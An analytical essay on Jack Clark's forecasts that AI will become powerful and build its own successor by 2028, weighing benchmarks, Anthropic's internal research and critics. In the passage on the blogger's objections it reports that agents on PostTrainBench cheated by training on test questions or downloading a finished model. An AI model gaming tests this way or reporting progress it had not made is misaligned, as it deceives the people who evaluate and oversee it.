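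The best evidence for the forecast comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof is better evidence of Claude's mathematical ability than of its ability to work alone.

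On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Clark described a clearer case of autonomy in *Import AI 480*. The startup Physical Superintelligence set up a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and on the third day of its run the system had a complete proof of a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008.

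These results go well beyond Amodei's criterion of proving unsolved theorems. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. Success there is weaker evidence of AI's ability in biology or fiction, where work is harder to check.

The forecast looks weakest on ordinary remote work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so progress has been very fast. Still, an agent that falls short of a professional on almost three projects in five is not more skilled than the most capable humans.

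Realtime-Bench consists of 50 games and web tasks in which a delay can cause failure, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. Clark reported the results in his newsletter, though they count against his forecast. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks under real-time conditions. When the researchers paused the clock while the models computed their next actions, those with high reasoning settings came closer to 70% or 80%. Test-time compute, which Clark had rightly seen as the way past the wall, therefore takes time as well as money. A model that worked at ten times human speed should have a much smaller drop in its score when the clock is running.

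Clark's word "buildable" makes the forecast harder to judge, because a company could build powerful AI without releasing it. Both low scores come from released models, and unreleased ones may do better. But even a model with double Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index would fail about one project in six. Almost nothing could prove Clark wrong if "buildable" meant only that a company has the knowledge and chips to build powerful AI, so the fairest test is whether any company has such a system, released or not. None had shown one by 5 December, so the end-of-2026 part of his forecast will probably fail on Amodei's full definition.

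The deadline for "running many copies" is the end of 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei still expected computing clusters to be able to run millions of copies by about then. Anthropic projected in its 2025 submission that training a single leading model in 2027 would take about five gigawatts of power, and in Amodei's definition the same computers would then run the copies. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay expected training systems of only two gigawatts in 2028 and five by the end of 2030. If the commenter is right, the number of copies may fall short of Amodei's millions even if the model is good enough.

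## The forecast that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028

On 4 May 2026, Clark posted a six-post thread on X about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds the next AI model. He gave it a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The thread announced a long essay in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, which made a narrower forecast.

### One successor or many

Clark described the event in two ways in the essay. Near the top he wrote of a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end of a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Neither version requires the successor to be better than the model that built it. Both describe an ability, so the forecast could come true without any company handing a real training run over to an AI. He put the chance at 30% for 2027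 and did not expect the event in 2026, though he thought a model well behind the frontier might train its successor within a year or two.

Recursive self-improvement requires much more than this, because each new system has to be better than the last at improving AI, and the gains have to keep coming. Suppose the first self-built model is 10 points better on some scale than the model that built it, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every generation builds its own successor, yet the total gain never passes 20 points. Someone who read only the thread could think Clark gave runaway self-improvement a 60% chance, when his evidence was about the first step, AI building its own successor.

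Clark has since used "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. At Oxford two weeks later, he described a self-built successor as "kicking off a process of recursive self-improvement", which separates building the successor from the process that follows. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with Marina Favaro in June, uses the term for the single step of an AI building its successor. He also told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 people would probably be able to tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do so. This version adds the condition that the successor be better. By June, according to Wisdom of Crowds, he was giving the timing as this decade and would name 2028 if pressed.

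### Mostly engineering

Clark argues that AI research consists mostly of engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appear only every few years. If AI can do each of the routine jobs, and can work long enough to do them in sequence, it can do most of what an AI company does. Clark supports this with a set of benchmarks, acknowledging that each has flaws and asking readers to look at the overall trend.

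| Test | What the AI has to do | Early score | Latest score in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in existing software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build systems for machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
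| PostTrainBench | Improve a small model with further training | None given | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for human researchers |
| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| Anthropic's speed-up test | Make code that trains a small model run faster | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

PostTrainBench matters most for the forecast because it tests whether one model can improve another. AI had reached only about half the human score on it. The 52-fold speed-up is far larger than the fourfold one that takes a skilled person four to eight hours, but as Anthropic later cautioned, it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't mean real training runs will speed up by that much.

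Clark overstated the METR result in his summary. He wrote that AI systems "can be trusted to independently work" on tasks that take a person tens of hours, but METR estimated that they succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about twelve hours. At that rate, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if nobody checked the work and retried failures. Automated checks can raise those odds a great deal, but then the forecast depends on how good the checks are.

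### What Clark counted against himself

The most important evidence against the forecast, as Clark admitted, was that AI had not yet come up with radical new ideas. He cited Move 37, a surprising move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wrote that ten years later, no more impressive machine insight had replaced it as the standard example, which he called "weakly bearish".

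His examples from mathematics were modest too. A team had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open mathematical problems left by Paul Erdős. The team got 13 solutions and considered one somewhat interesting. Clark acknowledged that mathematics and computer science might be unusually easy for AI. He also acknowledged that a computer can check an optimised kernel automatically, which is not true of most research. This part of the essay has become outdated fastest. The proofs of autumn 2026, including one of a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008, are much stronger evidence of inventiveness than anything he could cite in May, though they also come from mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check.

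His two claims about creativity are also in tension. In the middle of the essay, he argued that fairly uncreative AI could still improve itself, only more slowly. At the end, he said he did not expect AI to build its own successor in 2027 because AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI had not shown in a major way. Both claims can be true if a lack of creativity only slows research. But if research stalls without creativity, the essay's many engineering benchmarks support his 60% forecast much less than they seem to.

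### What the numbers imply

Clark gave a 30% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, which leaves 30 percentage points for 2028 itself. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, which he thinks is 70% likely, his figures imply that the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 falls from 60% to about 43% (0.30 ÷ 0.70). He wrote "60%+" at the top of the essay, so 43% is a minimum. A forecast of 65% would give 50%.

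He also wrote that if AI has not built its own successor by the end of 2028, the current technology probably has some fundamental deficiency that will take human invention to fix. Stating in advance what a miss would mean makes the forecast more useful than most, although a miss of a few months would be weak evidence of such a deficiency.

The other calculation is about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Clark imagined an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate and a line of models that each train the next. If errors compound and nobody corrects them, accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 95.1% after 50 generations and 60.6% after 500 (Clark printed 60.5%).

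The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody corrects errors. If checks caught nine errors in ten, the method would still be 95% accurate after 500 generations. The calculation also leaves "accuracy" undefined. At one new model a month, 500 generations would take almost 42 years. Clark's warning is therefore most relevant if AI builds successors far faster than companies build models now, which would also leave people the least time to check them.

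### The replies

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, responded on X by bringing up Clark's inside knowledge from working at Anthropic. Clark wrote in the essay that his reasoning came "primarily from public information", and nearly all the evidence he cited is public. But what he saw at work may have affected how much he trusted the public trends.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, objected that AI research faces physical limits. A blogger developed a similar objection at length in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, which put the chance below 10%. An AI researcher, however clever, has to wait for chips, memory, electricity and data centres, and a frontier training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Clark's essay only partly answers this. He acknowledged that frontier models are expensive and that slow physical work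 holds up fast digital work, but he made the second point about the wider economy. The objection is much stronger against rapid, repeated self-improvement than against his forecast, since a company that already has the chips for its next model could let an AI run the training.

The blogger's other reasons are harder to answer. Building a frontier model means choosing a research direction, dividing up scarce compute, interpreting unclear results and deciding whether the model is safe to release. The benchmarks in Clark's essay test little of this. On PostTrainBench, some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. An AI that did this while building its successor could report progress it hadn't made. Some of the gap between 60% and 10%, however, comes from different definitions. The blogger estimated the chance of a complete, repeating loop with "near-perfect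 levels of reliability", while Clark requires only that a model be able to train one successor.

Critics of the forecast most often raised the issue of creativity. The philosopher Dan Williams and the essayist Rohit Krishnan both did so on X. The Decoder reported a more specific version of the argument from Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher. He expected models to take over the work of junior researchers, but not to develop a long-term research agenda that leads through a series of breakthroughs. Clark would reply that most progress does not need such an agenda. That fairly describes the years between breakthroughs, but even then somebody has to decide which of many possible experiments to run with the available compute.

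Outside Anthropic, Clark also had the support of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A commenter on the blogger's essay asked how anyone would know if the forecast came true, since Anthropic was unlikely to let one Claude model build the next just to find out. Anthropic told Axios that it would publish more about how AI speeds up its own research. Outsiders will probably have to rely on such reports to tell whether the forecast has come true.

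### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In the June essay, the first large instalment, Favaro and Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which they warned was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the newest model multiplied their output by about four, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

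These numbers support the engineering half of Clark's argument. For the other half, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude judged the best model's idea better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

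The company had picked moments when people chose badly, so it ran the same test on 127 moments when they chose well. In those, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model with this record is useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but would make research worse if it replaced good researchers.

Favaro and Clark were more cautious than Clark had been a month earlier. They wrote "We are not there yet" and called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods could produce the judgement that AI lacks. Of three possible futures, they thought the evidence pointed to one in which AI does much of the work while people still set research directions. That could be a stage on the way to a self-built successor in 2028, so the two essays do not contradict each other. But the company's essay gave no date or probability, and did not mention that Clark had put the chance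 at 60%. Nolan noted that the essay appeared a week after Anthropic filed confidential papers for its stock market listing, when the company had reason to impress investors but also had to satisfy lawyers.

### TasteVal

Better evidence on judgement came from outside the company in October. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. There were eight research problems, and each attempt was given 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

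Each model's score is the computing time an expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to match it. A model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly safe to say that it beat the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

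The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months and did not accelerate. Models are thus reaching expert-level results much sooner, while their best work improves more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts produced none either, which weakens the result's apparent support for Clark's worry about creativity. About nine in ten of their submissions tuned or combined known methods, and the rest modified one. Clark can reasonably cite this as support for his view that research is mostly incremental, but the problems may also have been too small to give anyone a reason to invent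 something.

The study's setup also favors AI in other ways. The researchers chose the problems, each problem had a quick and reliable score, and a single chip has far less computing power than a frontier training run uses. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested scored roughly half as well, though with so few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

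AI models are still weakest at deciding which research is worth doing. In the TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked models to choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. It estimated that human researchers agree with experts' choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

On balance, the evidence since May has made Clark's forecast more plausible. AI can now choose experiments well when somebody supplies the problem and a way to score the answer, which few of his critics would have conceded in the spring. A 60% chance is defensible for a model that could train a successor when given the goal and the compute. It looks too high for an AI that does all the work of a frontier laboratory, because nobody has shown that AI can choose the right problems. Clark's expectation that AI would not build its own successor in 2026 has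 held so far. A passage about Claude that Willison quoted on 11 November still placed recursive self-improvement in the future, with the phrase "as we approach recursive self-improvement".

### "The singularity is here"

In October, Clark said in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He confirmed in his newsletter a few weeks later that he was using the word in his own sense, to mean progress too fast for people to follow, so he was not claiming that the forecast had come true two years early.

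The claim is consistent with the May forecast because he defines the singularity by whether people can keep up with discoveries, while the forecast is about whether AI still needs people to build it. On the second point, he said in Bangkok only that AI was "contributing to its own development".

Clark invited confusion, however, by quoting the writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 about what would follow when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Vinge expected that progress to include creating still more intelligent beings, at ever shorter intervals. That is very close to recursive self-improvement, and by Vinge's standard Clark's announcement was premature. DWealth News' *Wait, Did the Singularity Already Happen?* reports that critics made the same objection in July to similar remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointing out that rapid progress is different from the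 singularity in its classical sense.

Clark's own definition is hard to test, because even in 1990 no scientist could keep up with all of science. In the lecture he cited AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. These examples show that AI is speeding up parts of science. His best example of people falling behind is the quantum computing proof that an AI system found within three days, because a computer could confirm that it was correct before mathematicians understood it.

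Some of the coverage changed his meaning. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) described the singularity as AI developing beyond human control, which is more alarming than Clark's meaning of science moving too fast to follow. The article also reported that Clark said AI was still under control, and that only "a few short years" remained to build safeguards.

He also presented an internal Anthropic projection that AI could, under certain conditions, raise American economic output by nearly half, to $44 trillion, by 2030. That would require growth of roughly 10% a year, at least twice the 3–5% he had expected from AI in March 2025. Clark conceded that the projection sounded exaggerated and depended on continued technical progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) called the economic payoff uncertain and cited an IMF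 staff note that it would depend on infrastructure and adoption. The objection is sensible because a discovery adds little to output until businesses use it.

### The shorter forecasts of May 2026

Several other predictions attributed to Clark circulated on X and in the press in May. They come from his Oxford lecture of 20 May, which he published in *Import AI 458*.

| Date | Forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
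|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to matter both for science and for the risk of bioweapons | Probably met |
| April 2027 | People and an AI make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | Not due |
| November 2027 | Companies run by AI earn tens of millions of dollars | Not due |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots do useful work alongside tradespeople | Not due |
| December 2028 | AI designs its own successors | Not due |

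Some accounts misstated the forecasts as they spread. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which relied on The Guardian, describes the AI-run companies as earning "millions", a much lower threshold than tens of millions. In *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, an attendee wrote that a joint team would win a Nobel Prize in April 2027, but Clark forecast only that the discovery would happen by then. Prizes often come decades after a discovery, so this forecast may remain unresolved long after its date. The mathematical proofs of 2026 will not settle it because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

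The biology forecast is the only one of the five whose deadline has passed. AI-designed viruses and drug candidates fit the forecast's scientific half. For the other half, Clark wrote only that AI would be relevant to "potentially proliferating bioweapon risks", which is so vague that it would be hard to get wrong. He was probably right, but researchers were already using AI in biology when he made the forecast, so it is weak evidence of his ability to predict.
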